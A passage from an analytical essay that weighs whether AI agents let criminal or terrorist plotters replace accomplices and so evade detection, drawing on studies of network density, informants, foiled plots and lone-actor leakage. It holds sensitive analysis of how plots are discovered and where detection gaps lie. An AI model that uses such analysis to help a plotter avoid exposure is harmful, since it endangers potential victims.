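Making people easier to direct also tends to bring more of them into a plot, whereas replacing accomplices with agents leaves fewer. A recruit who joins the cause is another accomplice who can inform. Someone hired for a task who doesn't know about the plot isn't counted in n, the number of people who do, but can still tell the police what they saw.

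### What the view predicts

If the view is right, groups should be able to commit the same crime with fewer people knowing about it. Vanda Felbab-Brown and Diana Paz García, in Brookings' *How technology is transforming crime and terrorism* (2026), expect criminal and militant groups to shed accountants, lookouts, smugglers and fighters. They also mention that synthetic drugs have already cut the number of people needed for drug production from tens of thousands to hundreds. Groups could therefore shrink for reasons other than AI, so a fair test would look at the jobs that agents can do.

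Felbab-Brown and Paz García note that criminals and militants win political support by employing people who can't find legal work. Groups that hire fewer people would lose some of that support and might have to rely more on coercion. They would have fewer employees who could inform on them, but their neighbours might become more willing to do so.

The view also predicts more attempts by individuals. Using the British government's scale for intelligence judgements, Kempkey and colleagues rate increases in both the number of attempts and the share that succeed as a "realistic possibility" in the near term and "likely or probable" as agents improve. The ratings give the likelihood of an increase, not its size, and depend on capable AI reaching these individuals. Several plotters used AI for planning in 2025, but there is limited evidence that it worked better for them than older methods would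 have. Even CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which expects a more limited overall effect than pessimists fear, accepts that AI may empower individual terrorists. If Amodei is right about motive and ability, the new attackers should also be less skilled and less educated than earlier ones.

Informants should open a smaller share of cases. With the invented rates used earlier, h = 0.1 for each person and a = 0.3 for the agents, nine accomplices account for 90% of the hazard in a group of ten without agents. Two accomplices account for a third of the hazard in a group of three with agents. For a person working alone the share is zero, and police would have to learn of the plot in another way, such as from a purchase, a worried relative or a report from an AI company. The share is better evidence than the number of cases informants open, which could fall because police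 recruited fewer informants.

Finally, a given number of people should be able to carry out larger plots. Felbab-Brown and Paz García expect a handful of people using automated scams to reach millions of victims. Investigators could check this by measuring the money stolen or the number of victims per convicted member. A group that gains from agents can either shrink or keep its members and do more, so steady group sizes would not refute the view if the harm per member rose. If neither group size nor harm per member changed in the kinds of crime where agents can do much of the work, the view would be hard to defend.

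Supporters of this argument could reply that adoption takes time. In 2007, Fishman and his colleagues at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center wondered why al-Qaeda made so little use of social media. Three years later, the group was adopting it in earnest. A similar delay could explain a lack of evidence for a while, but not indefinitely. Fishman thinks terrorists will probably carry out attacks with AI-guided weapons within the next few years.

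## The case that the trade-off survives

Clear evidence of change may be scarce because adoption has been slow. Sceptics have a simpler explanation, that agents don't solve the problems that stop most plots. They argue that plotters seldom fail for lack of helpers, so software that replaces helpers is of little use to them. They also argue that agents expose their users in new ways and don't change the risks of physical work. Each of these arguments could be right even if the others were wrong.

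### What plotters lack

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, of Coventry University, made the case about AI as a helper in May 2026 in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. They accept that generative AI makes some terrorist work faster and cheaper, but the Center's *From the Editors* quotes them as finding "limited evidence that [such tools] fundamentally alter the nature of terrorism".

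Glazzard and his colleagues use the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance to analyse what generative AI offers terrorists. An affordance is what a thing lets a particular user do, whatever its designer intended. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA found that a cheap Swiss timer, made to remind motorists when their parking would expire, worked well in bombs. Generative AI is easy to get, and it speeds up propaganda and research. However, terrorists could already study a target from a laptop, and a chatbot's answers may be made up. More propaganda doesn't necessarily win more recruits either, because everyone else is producing more material for the same audience.

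Glazzard and his two colleagues also argue from history that terrorists have quickly adopted new means of communication, from newspapers to livestreaming, but for attacks have preferred whatever is cheap, reliable and simple. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". Nobody has yet been able to attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation with confidence, according to Glazzard and his colleagues, and terrorists have meanwhile turned to knives and vehicles.

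One person can carry out a knife attack, so software that replaces a team gives that attacker no advantage in the trade-off between capacity and secrecy. Glazzard and his colleagues also cite an unpublished paper by the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI. He thought they had no operational need for it.

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, in their July 2026 analysis for CSIS, explain why terrorist organisations are reluctant to try new methods. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. The old methods work well enough, with guns and a few types of bomb accounting for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Extensive testing also gives intelligence agencies more chances to watch or infiltrate the group. A planner who spends six months learning to use AI agents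 is therefore exposed for six more months before gaining anything.

Byman and Subrahmanian add that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics. Advanced operations also need trust, money and practical experience, and AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. They also concede that it may let smaller actors do work that once took a larger organisation, which is much of what the other side claims.

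### Skills that pass between people

Software may be unable to replace some of what accomplices contribute. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues this about tacit knowledge, which is hard-to-record practical skill that people learn by doing or from one another.

Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon that scientists at a Russian institute had designed. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received detailed instructions and samples but needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment, staff and conditions took three more years of tests, and the result still differed from the original.

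Ouagrham-Gormley locates such knowledge in both individuals and teams. Individuals have skills they may not be aware of, which others learn by working beside them for a long time. A team also develops knowledge that no single member fully has and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Instructions written by a scientist or an AI system contain neither kind of knowledge, and a beginner can't tell when AI-generated instructions are wrong.

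Similarly, Broekaert and Clarke report in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the quality of the Islamic State's vehicle bombs fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had been killed.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Ouagrham-Gormley observes that most covert weapons programmes start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection, which hinders learning. Members who are kept apart for safety can't teach each other. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a planner who replaces a team with agents removes the risk its members posed but also loses their skills.

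With the invented rates used earlier, a ten-person plot has a 37% chance of staying hidden for a year, and one person with agents has a 67% chance. If one hidden plot in twenty succeeds, about 18 of every thousand ten-person plots succeed, compared with 34 of every thousand plots by one person with agents. That is nearly double, although most plots still fail. But if the lone planner is also less competent, and only one hidden plot in forty succeeds, the 34 falls to 17 and the advantage is gone. The dispute is therefore partly about how much worse people perform without accomplices.

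Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is strongest for biological weapons, which require an unusual amount of hands-on skill at many stages. It is much less informative about fraud or keeping the accounts for a laptop theft.

### How much the past can prove

Supporters of the opposite view can reply that a lack of past use is weak evidence when the technology changes within months. The claim that jihadists were hardly using generative AI was soon contradicted. In July 2026, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published a study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said both of its main factions used AI to plan attacks, work on weapons and review operations afterwards. Both factions had set up specialist AI units. Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren't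 Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that, by their own account, they began using AI years ago.

The study seriously weakens the claim that terrorists use AI slowly and mostly for propaganda, but it is much weaker evidence that AI frees anyone from the trade-off. Juelich did not measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than without it, and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. One former fighter said that the group had once sent 200 men and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. Raiding parties could be smaller, but the organisation behind them had gained trainers, account managers and a new unit. One training session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters, which is feasible for an insurgent army with camps but would be reckless for a secret cell in a city.

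Smaller plots have also begun to involve AI. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (October 2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which plotters used generative AI. Broekaert and Clarke argue that few cases are documented because researchers can see so little, since many foiled plots never become public. That is a fair reason not to treat a lack of public cases as proof of safety, but hidden cases can't count as evidence that AI has weakened the trade-off.

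According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible possibility. This would probably not persuade Glazzard and his colleagues, who warn of an "availability cascade", in which people find a danger more plausible because they keep hearing about it. They recall how fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq.

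Much of the sceptical literature is about chatbots rather than agents. Evidence that chatbots add little to a plot doesn't settle whether agents can do an accomplice's job, because a chatbot replaces a manual or an adviser, while an agent might replace a group's bookkeeper.

The reply works better against some of the sceptics' points than others. Conservative groups adopt tools once they become cheap and ordinary, and Byman and Subrahmanian themselves expect extremists to exploit AI as it becomes part of everyday software. Their argument therefore implies a delay in adoption, and agents may soon meet the standards by which terrorists rejected earlier inventions. Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is harder to answer this way, because even an agent that plans better can't give its user hands-on skill.

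### One exposure for another

Even if the sceptics are wrong about helpers and the woman planning the warehouse theft finds software as good as any bookkeeper, the company that hosts it may still hold a copy of her instructions. Chat records have already turned up in terrorism investigations. Broekaert and Clarke describe an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser whom Austrian authorities arrested in April 2025 on suspicion of planning to target the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque in Vienna. Investigators found no imminent plot but did find chat logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. A friend who heard the same things might have forgotten much of it or kept quiet out of loyalty.

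Better planning software also does not remove the physical part of a plot, or the people and places it involves. More ambitious weapons still require specialised materials, and covert programmes still face export controls and inspections. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that export controls force these programmes to buy from several sources, whose goods may not work together, so the programmes have to do more experiments. Even the threat of an inspection can make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy some of its stock, as happened in Iraq and the Soviet Union and with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

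Some models, however, run where no provider can monitor them. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models available for download from one popular website on 26 May 2026. The count doesn't measure how many could carry out a long task unaided, but a planner needs only one that can. Broekaert and Clarke consider downloadable models more worrying in some ways than hosted ones.

They also think chatbots might ease a problem that Shapiro identified, which is that terrorists have less time to plan when they spend time staying hidden. A plotter who gets advice from software has more time and sends fewer messages to other people.

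But Broekaert and Clarke note that models people run on their own machines are often significantly less powerful than the best hosted ones. The planner may therefore have to choose between a more capable helper that a company can watch and a weaker one that it can't. This is the same efficiency-security trade-off, with software replacing the accomplice. How much it matters depends on how much worse the weaker model is at the work she needs done. If it can keep the accounts perfectly well, she loses nothing by choosing it.

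Records also help prevent an attack only if somebody reads them in time. A chat log that police read afterward helps only to convict the attacker. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) describes a growing cluster of violent extremist incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which the usual counterterrorism tools, such as informants and social media monitoring, almost never revealed AI's role.

The need for physical work is harder to avoid, at least for theft and violence. It matters much less for online fraud, where the whole crime may consist of messages and payments. The sceptics' case about exposure is therefore stronger for plots that require people to move things than for those carried out entirely on computers.

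### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that agents can save a plotter some work. They disagree on four questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. Do fewer ties make a group harder to detect? If accomplices cause most of a plot's exposure, replacing them should help a great deal. If the police usually find plots through purchases, surveillance or luck, it should help much less.

2. Do people who act alone stay hidden? If lone actors often give themselves away, a planner who replaces her team takes on their weaknesses along with their secrecy.

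3. Which of an accomplice's jobs can agents do? Bookkeeping and research look easiest. Sceptics doubt that software can supply practical skill, physical access or the nerve to go through with an attack.

4. Do the substitutes expose their user? Agents may leave records, and strangers hired for the physical work may talk. If they add as much risk as the accomplices did, the planner is no safer.

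## Whether fewer ties make a group harder to detect

If ties expose covert groups, a group that is about to attack should have as few as possible, and police should discover most plots through people who know about them. Records of real groups mostly contradict the first prediction. Records of how plots were discovered fit the second better, although many of the people who gave plots away were not accomplices.

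### Attack networks grow denser

Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Covert or Convenient?*, tested two accounts of how attack networks form. In one, terrorists protect themselves by making as few connections as possible. In the other, attack networks resemble many ordinary networks, in which a few people have very many connections. Helfstein and Wright followed six networks over time, and neither account fitted. The sample is small and includes only networks that formed around attacks, so it can't show how many sparser groups went undetected or gave up.

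Researchers at Penn State and IBM UK later analysed eleven networks, including the one behind the Bali bombings of 2002. They used a statistical model that separately estimates how likely two people are to form a tie and how likely they are to lose one. *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks*, a summary from the British-American defence research programme DAIS, reports that the networks became better connected as the year of the attack approached, then lost many of their connections when the authorities broke them up afterwards. People who already had many ties gained more in the last years before an attack.

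This suggests that groups accept more exposure when they need to coordinate. But the data record ties by year, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a tie from the attack year formed before or after the attack. They also had to leave out networks whose ties never changed, because the model can't be fitted to them, and this removed the cases that would have counted against a general rise. Some people appear in several of the networks, so the eleven networks provide fewer than eleven independent tests.

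It is harder to say whether those extra ties help or hurt. *Success, Lethality, and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda* (Helfstein and Wright, 2011) examines 23 attacks and failed plots from 1993 to 2003, taken from the same database as the eleven networks. It sorts the plots by how close the plotters were to al-Qaeda's leaders and measures each cell's density, the share of possible pairs that have a tie. Plots run by the leaders succeeded half the time. Sympathisers with no direct link to the leaders had smaller, denser cells and succeeded more often.

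Across the 23 cases that Helfstein and Wright list, network density barely predicts whether a plot succeeds. Mean density is 0.49 for the fourteen successes and 0.44 for the nine failures, but the median is slightly lower for successes (0.42) than for failures (0.44). Both attacks by sympathisers succeeded, but two cases are too few to conclude that small, close-knit groups do best.

Whether secrecy makes networks sparse or dense is still disputed. Everton and Cunningham note in *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment* that there is evidence for several views, which is unsurprising with samples this small.

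### What an arrest does to a network

Italian police accidentally produced a rare record of a drug-smuggling network before and after the arrest of one of its central figures. From November 2008, investigators in Reggio Calabria listened to the network, which smuggled cocaine and hashish from Spain to Italy. In June 2009, their colleagues in Trento, who were watching some of the same people, arrested the man, whose haulage company carried many of the drugs. The investigators in Reggio Calabria kept listening for another year.

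After the arrest, the network's density fell from 0.07 to 0.05, and the average member's number of contacts from 4.6 to 3.2. High-ranking members took less part in daily business for a while. Later, more messages went through go-betweens. One trafficker, for example, stopped talking directly to some of his buyers in Calabria and passed messages through an associate who lived there. The group seems to have chosen security after the shock, but its business also shrank, from ten consignments organised in the seven months before the arrest to one in the six and a half months after it.

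The network may also have made fewer calls because it had less business. It lost its lorries and a group of Romanian suppliers because of the arrest, and people with fewer drugs to move have less to discuss. Calls had already begun to fall in May, a month before the arrest, and police had been seizing shipments all along. One case isn't enough to tell whether the calls fell because of caution or lost business.

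The network's extra caution didn't stop police from arresting most of its members in July 2010. The members already suspected that police were tapping their phones, and they changed SIM cards often and spoke in code. But they used the code badly, and one member called the drugs "shoes" and then complained that their quality was only 70%. Cutting ties may make a group harder to find, but it helps much less once investigators are listening to its calls.

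Manzi and Calderoni used a simulation to compare many groups under the same pressure. They used the court file on a Naples clan to model a drug-trafficking organisation that starts with 44 members. They ran each version 1,000 times over five simulated years. Groups that favoured efficiency bought larger quantities and recruited for skill, while those that favoured security bought less and recruited people they trusted.

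In one scenario, every group suffered a single round of mass arrests after two years. The efficient groups usually did better:

| Share of members arrested | Efficient groups still active after five years | Secure groups still active after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 12.4% |

In a second scenario, police raided efficient groups earlier, more often and harder. Secure groups then survived more often, except when each raid removed only about a tenth of the members.

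The simulation can't show that secure groups are harder to detect, because Manzi and Calderoni built that assumption into it. Each month, an efficient group had a 90% chance of losing a member to a routine arrest, compared with 10% for a secure group. The assumption is reasonable, and they explain that without some such penalty the efficient groups would automatically come out ahead.

The simulation is more informative about the drawbacks of caution. About 97% of the collapses happened because a group could no longer cover its costs, often after arrests had weakened it. Even without mass arrests, fewer than half of the secure groups lasted five years, compared with about 85% of the efficient ones. AI agents could reduce this disadvantage if they let a cautious group do more business without recruiting. Groups that already struggle because they keep their numbers down would gain the most.

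### The groups nobody recorded

Records of covert networks mostly cover groups that attacked or got caught, and the groups that hid best are missing. Grimes's sample of exposed conspiracies has the same gap.

Police files alone can't show whether sparse groups are harder to detect, because they leave out the groups that nobody found. Suppose there are 50 sparse covert groups and 50 dense ones, and police uncover 5 of the sparse groups and 25 of the dense ones. The dense groups were five times as likely to be found, but a researcher who sees only the files may conclude that most covert groups don't limit their ties. The files would look the same if both kinds were equally easy to find and dense groups were five times as common.

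Data on ties come largely from police and court files. Investigators look hardest at people they already suspect, so a man may seem central partly because they tapped his phone first. After an attack, they also have more reason to reconstruct the plot's last year than the year when two of its members met at a mosque or a football club. Some of the rise in ties before an attack could therefore come from more thorough records of that period. DAIS warns of possible bias in how its data were collected.

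The released files leave out groups that police never found and months they never examined. These gaps could bias the evidence even if the shape of the network doesn't affect which files officials release, as is probably the case.

The nature of the work, rather than secrecy, may be what shapes these networks. A protection racket needs more people, in more frequent contact, than a wholesale drugs business. An extortionist may even want word of his threats to spread, so that other shopkeepers pay promptly. Lawful firms also keep plenty of secrets, while some illegal trade is barely hidden. In a survey of businesses about crime, 44% said that someone had offered them stolen, counterfeit or contraband goods, and almost none of this was reported to the police.

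To separate the effects of secrecy and of the work itself on how much members talk, researchers would have to compare covert groups with lawful ones that do similar things, but systematic comparisons are lacking. If the work determines how much people talk, AI agents that take it over will reduce contact even in groups that give no thought to security. Little contact therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that a group is being careful.

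### How plots have come to light

Counts of how the authorities discovered plots get closer to the question, because they don't depend on anyone's map of a network. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010, using press reports, government statements and court records. In 128 of them, police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped the plot before the attackers were in place. Dahl then recorded what had helped to stop each one, and some plots appear under more than one heading:

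| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 (74%) | 14 (36%) |
| Intercepted calls, email or internet activity | 11 (12%) | 6 (15%) |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 (9%) | 1 (3%) |
| Intelligence or security operations overseas | 7 (8%) | 22 (56%) |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 (8%) | 4 (10%) |
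| Other police work | 6 (7%) | 2 (5%) |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 (6%) | 0 |

The 74% is weaker evidence than it first appears that people are a plot's main weakness, because Dahl's largest category mixes accomplices with strangers. Four men who planned to attack a synagogue in the Bronx were apparently discovered when they tried to recruit an informant. If software had done the work they wanted help with, they might not have approached him. The men who planned to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey were discovered without any accomplice talking. They took a video of their weapons training to a shop to have it copied, and an employee saw it and called the police. The FBI sent in an informant only after that.

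Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011), in *Building on Clues*, separate these cases better, because they recorded the first clue to each plot. They found 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009, of which the authorities foiled 68. The first clues to those 68 were:

- a report of a specific plot in 29 cases, of which 12 were tips from the public, 12 came from plotters who approached an undercover agent or informant, 3 came from plotters looking for partners online and 2 were threats the plotters sent to their targets;
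- links to known suspects or earlier terrorist activity in 17 cases;
- a criminal investigation with no apparent connection to terrorism in 12 cases;
- a report of suspicious behaviour in 10 cases.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much exposure a planner could avoid by needing fewer people. In 15 cases, or 22%, the plotters gave themselves away while looking for help or offering to join in. Adding every public tip and every link to known suspects or earlier terrorism brings the total to 44, or 65%. That is surely too high, since some tips come from relatives and passers-by rather than people the planner needed. The true share is probably well between these figures, so agents could make some plots much harder to detect without hiding most of them.

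Physical preparations may not be enough to reveal a plot. Stockpiles of weapons or materials were not the first clue to any of the foiled plots, though they were among the most common things investigators found once something else had made them look. A planner who recruits nobody still has to gather materials, but police may have no reason to search for them. However, half of the criminal investigations that uncovered a plot began with ordinary matters such as traffic stops and parole violations, which can also happen to someone working alone.

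Strom and colleagues also compared plots by the number of people involved. Nearly 30% of plots by individuals reached the point of attack, compared with 16% of plots by groups. This fits the theory, but large groups carried out a higher share of their plots (20%) than small groups did (about 11%). Those two percentages are based on only five attacks by large groups and three by small ones. People acting alone may also choose simpler attacks, such as shootings, which leave less time for anyone to intervene. The figures therefore don't show that each person removed from a plot makes it safer for the rest.

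A later project covered mass attacks with personal as well as ideological motives. John Hollywood, who worked on both projects, told Carmichael in an interview that the later one grew out of the counterterrorism research. The National Institute of Justice's *Protecting Against Mass Attacks* reports that the later project analysed more than 600 plots, and that public reporting stopped almost two-thirds of the foiled plots it highlights. In *Building on Clues*, the public supplied the first clue in 20 of 68 cases (29%). The gap suggests that ordinary people notice a great deal even when there is no terrorist cell to infiltrate. It doesn't mean that the public has become more watchful, because the projects counted different kinds of plots in different ways.

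Dahl points out that his list of failed plots can't show whether informants and tips were just as common in plots that succeeded, and the other counts share this weakness. Strom and colleagues did include attacks that went ahead, and found that the authorities had received some earlier clue in 7 of the 18. Exposure stops a plot only if somebody acts on it. Before the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, for instance, the bomber's father had warned American officials about his son's extremist views.

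Human sources may also look more important, relative to surveillance, than they are. Informants work where police send them, and defence lawyers often accuse them of drawing people into crimes they would not otherwise have planned. Intelligence agencies also have good reason not to disclose plots they discovered through intercepted messages. But the gap between 66 plots and 11 in Dahl's domestic cases is wide enough that human sources would probably still be well ahead after correcting for these biases.

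### What might disappear from view

If contact rises before an attack because people have work to coordinate, handing that work to software should make the rise smaller. In the warehouse plot, replacing the bookkeeper and the man who knows buyers with agents cuts the number of possible pairs of members from 45 to 28. An agent could also track prices, schedules and tasks that the remaining members would otherwise need to discuss. The week before the theft might then look much like any other to someone who could see only the messages between people.

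Studies of real networks support this prediction only weakly. They suggest that ties increase before an attack, but they measure relationships from year to year, so they can't show whether contact rises in the final week. They also don't show what the new ties were for. Some of the contact may have been planning that software could do. Some was probably rehearsal, reassurance or keeping an eye on each other, and plotters might want more of that if they felt less sure of a smaller team. If the delivery moves to another day, an agent can change the schedule, but the driver and the clerk still have to hear about it.

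It is also unclear how much harder detection would become. Interception helped to stop only 11 of the 89 domestic plots Dahl studied. Strom and colleagues found just three foiled plots in which investigators opened a full inquiry because they had connected a new clue to existing intelligence or another terrorism case. Secret cases would raise both numbers. But on the public record, police have seldom found plots by noticing that a group was talking more. They have relied much more on tips from people who heard about a plot or saw part of it. Police would lose more of those tips if a planner no longer needed to ask anyone for help than if accomplices sent fewer messages.

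A direct test would compare otherwise similar plots with and without AI agents. Investigators would need the dates of members' messages to each other and of their instructions to the agents over the same weeks. If the number of messages stayed flat while the number of instructions rose, coordination would have moved from the human network into records held elsewhere.

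## Whether people who act alone stay hidden

Lone terrorists are the nearest precedent for a planner who gives AI agents all the work that accomplices would do. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, reports that researchers consider lone actors harder to catch than members of groups because they have a "limited footprint". Some evidence supports this. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites research on 476 terrorist incidents in the United States, in which groups carried out three times as many preparatory activities as lone actors. But lone actors' preparations can still be noticed, and most lone actors also talk about their plans.

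### What other people knew

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who carried out or planned attacks alone. Other people generally knew about the person's grievance, beliefs or intent to use violence, and the attacks were rarely sudden or impulsive. Schuurman and colleagues looked more closely at 55 cases from Europe and North America. Of these, 43 came from the set of 119, so the two studies are not independent.

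Most of this research relies on press reports and court records. *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?* by Gill, Corner and colleagues instead uses an anonymised dataset that British police analysts compiled from police files, intelligence reports and interviews with case officers. It covers 49 people who carried out or planned attacks between 1995 and 2015.

WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019) summarises an FBI study of 52 completed attacks in the United States from 1972 to 2015. In 25% of cases, at least one other person knew about the attacker's research, planning or preparation. But 96% of the attackers had produced writing or videos for others to see, and in every case bystanders had expressed concern about the attacker's behaviour at some point.

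The largest set of cases comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. In *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016) collected 120 cases from 2000 to 2014 across 30 European countries. In a policy paper of the same title, Ellis and Pantucci (2016) report that 46% of the people in the set leaked their views or intentions. A later review of 109 sources by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, also called *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, reports that 35% revealed only beliefs, 44% revealed some intention to act and 21% revealed details of the attack. These shares add up to 100%, so they presumably describe only the people who leaked. If so, about 30% of the whole set revealed at least an intention to act, and about 10% revealed details of the attack.

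| Study | Cases | Others knew of beliefs | Others knew of intent | Others knew of preparations or plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | 119 attacks and plots | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 attacks and plots | 86% | 26% (specific intentions) | 58% (signs of suspicious, potentially violent activity) |
| Gill and colleagues, police files | 49 attacks and plots | "most cases" | 73.5% (a desire to hurt others) | 63.3% |
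| WaterISAC, on the FBI study | 52 attacks | not given | not given | 25% |
| Ellis and Pantucci | 120 attacks and plots | 46% (any leakage) | about 30% | about 10% |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. A man who tells his colleagues that he admires a terrorist has revealed his beliefs but not a plot. In Schuurman and colleagues' cases, 86% of lone actors leaked their beliefs, while 26% leaked specific intentions, such as a plan to kill a particular person. The researchers also point out that far more people make threats than act on them. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate of how often lone actors expose their plots.

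The figures also depend on the sources. Journalists report what interests them, and Ellis and colleagues warn that many entries in the RUSI database are "unknown". If nobody wrote about a conversation, a researcher can't count it. Police files record more conversations than news reports do, which may explain why the British figures are so much higher than RUSI's. Schuurman and colleagues chose their cases partly because a lot of information was available about the planning, which probably favoured people who left more evidence.

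Several of the datasets also include people who didn't act alone. RUSI counted pairs and groups of three, and the British police data include pairs. VOX-Pol's *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* explains that such pairs often formed when one person recruited the other for the attack. Pairs are therefore useful for studying terrorists outside organisations, but less useful for judging how a person with no accomplices behaves. Schuurman and colleagues excluded pairs.

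The FBI's 25% probably differs from the other figures largely because its study covers only completed attacks. When somebody learns of a plot and calls the police, the plot often fails and so isn't counted. Suppose that other people know about 58 of 100 plots. If all 42 secret plots go ahead but only 14 of the other 58 do, somebody else will have known about 14 of the 56 completed attacks, or 25%. Differences in definition may also explain part of the gap, but interventions alone could produce it.

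Including foiled plots creates the opposite problem. As with covert networks, the best-hidden cases are missing, because someone who plans an attack, tells nobody and then gives up leaves nothing to record. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their database misses plots that people abandoned or the authorities disrupted early.

An invented example shows both biases. Of 100 lone plotters, 50 tell somebody and 50 don't. Among those who tell, police stop 25, 10 attack and 15 give up. Among those who don't, police find 5 by chance, 15 attack and 30 give up. The true share who told somebody is 50%, but it is 64% (35 of 55) in a dataset of attacks and foiled plots, and 40% (10 of 25) in a dataset of attacks alone.

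Some direct evidence of this effect comes from *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2023), which used court records on 31 people in the United States whom the Islamic State had inspired. Of the 31, 26 (84%) leaked something. Only 2 of those 26 started their attack, compared with 3 of the 5 who leaked nothing.

The sample is very small and unusual. Everyone in it was convicted, so it leaves out attackers who died. Only 12 of the 31 acted entirely alone. Undercover FBI agents or informants had been in contact with 22 of the 26 who leaked and with none of the others. Some of the leaks therefore went to the FBI itself, which was then well placed to prevent the attack.

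Hindsight may inflate all the figures. After an attack, investigators go back through years of posts and conversations that nobody would otherwise have examined. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) looked back at the deadliest attack on Jews in American history and found 72% of the warning signs on a standard checklist.

The uncertainty is large enough to change the result of the exposure formula introduced earlier. Under the invented rates used there, a group of ten has a total yearly hazard of 1. One person whose agents add 0.3 is safer than that group only if her own yearly hazard is below 0.7. If a plot lasts a year and there is a 58% chance that somebody learns of the preparations, the hazard of that happening is about 0.87, and she would have been safer with the group. The FBI's 25% gives a hazard of only 0.29, which would make her safer alone. But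 not everyone who learns of a plot reports it. If one in three did, the 0.87 would also fall to 0.29.

### Alone, but seldom isolated

Many lone actors didn't choose to work alone for secrecy. In *End of the Lone Wolf* (2019), Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues argue that they are more often alone because of poor social skills, their temperament or mental health problems. Brunon Kwiecień, whom Polish authorities arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament, seems to have gone ahead alone only after failing to recruit a cell. David Copeland, who killed three people with nail bombs in London in 1999, may also have tried to form a cell.

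These people usually stay in touch with others who share their views. In the 55 cases, 62% had contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists, and 31% had belonged to or taken part in such a group. Others helped with planning in 16% of cases and with preparation in 29%. Timothy McVeigh, for example, had help from Terry Nichols before he killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. *End of the Lone Wolf* concludes that truly solitary attackers are so rare that they shouldn't define a separate type of terrorism.

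The RUSI data suggest somewhat more isolation, since about two-thirds of the people in them had never been active in an extremist group. But a person outside any group still has relatives, colleagues and neighbours. In 34% of the cases, somebody noticed a change in behaviour, such as growing distance from the family or a new style of dress.

Police also find lone actors by accident. RUSI's researchers excluded people identified during or just after an attack. Chance played a part in 40% of the remaining right-wing cases. One man injured himself testing a device, and police discovered another man's plans after arresting him for urinating on a railway platform. By contrast, 88% of interventions against religiously inspired plotters came from intelligence work, probably because the security services were watching those circles more closely.

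None of these accidents required an accomplice, and an AI agent wouldn't have prevented the arrest on the platform. But agents might have spared Kwiecień or Copeland the risk of looking for recruits. Kenyon and colleagues report that about a third of the lone actors in Gill, Horgan and Deckert's data tried to recruit others.

### Why they talk

Lone actors often neglect secrecy, even though it would seem to be the main advantage of working alone. Schuurman and colleagues found that only 26% of them took steps to keep their plot secret. The sources had no information on another 18%, so even if all of those did too, the total would be less than half. Inexperience and carelessness explain some of this, but many also had reasons to talk.

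One reason people who act alone may not stay hidden is that they want recognition. Kenyon and colleagues cite research suggesting that status, fame and a sense of belonging matter more to many lone actors than keeping a low profile. They also describe what Paul Gill calls the lone-actor terrorist's dilemma. If an attacker explains nothing beforehand, the public may take him for a madman and ignore his cause. Explaining himself beforehand makes the attack politically useful but gives others a chance to stop it.

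Others want approval. About one in six of the 119 people in the set directly asked a religious, political or other leader to tell them that violence was legitimate. Some need practical help, and the person who provides it may not know what it is for.

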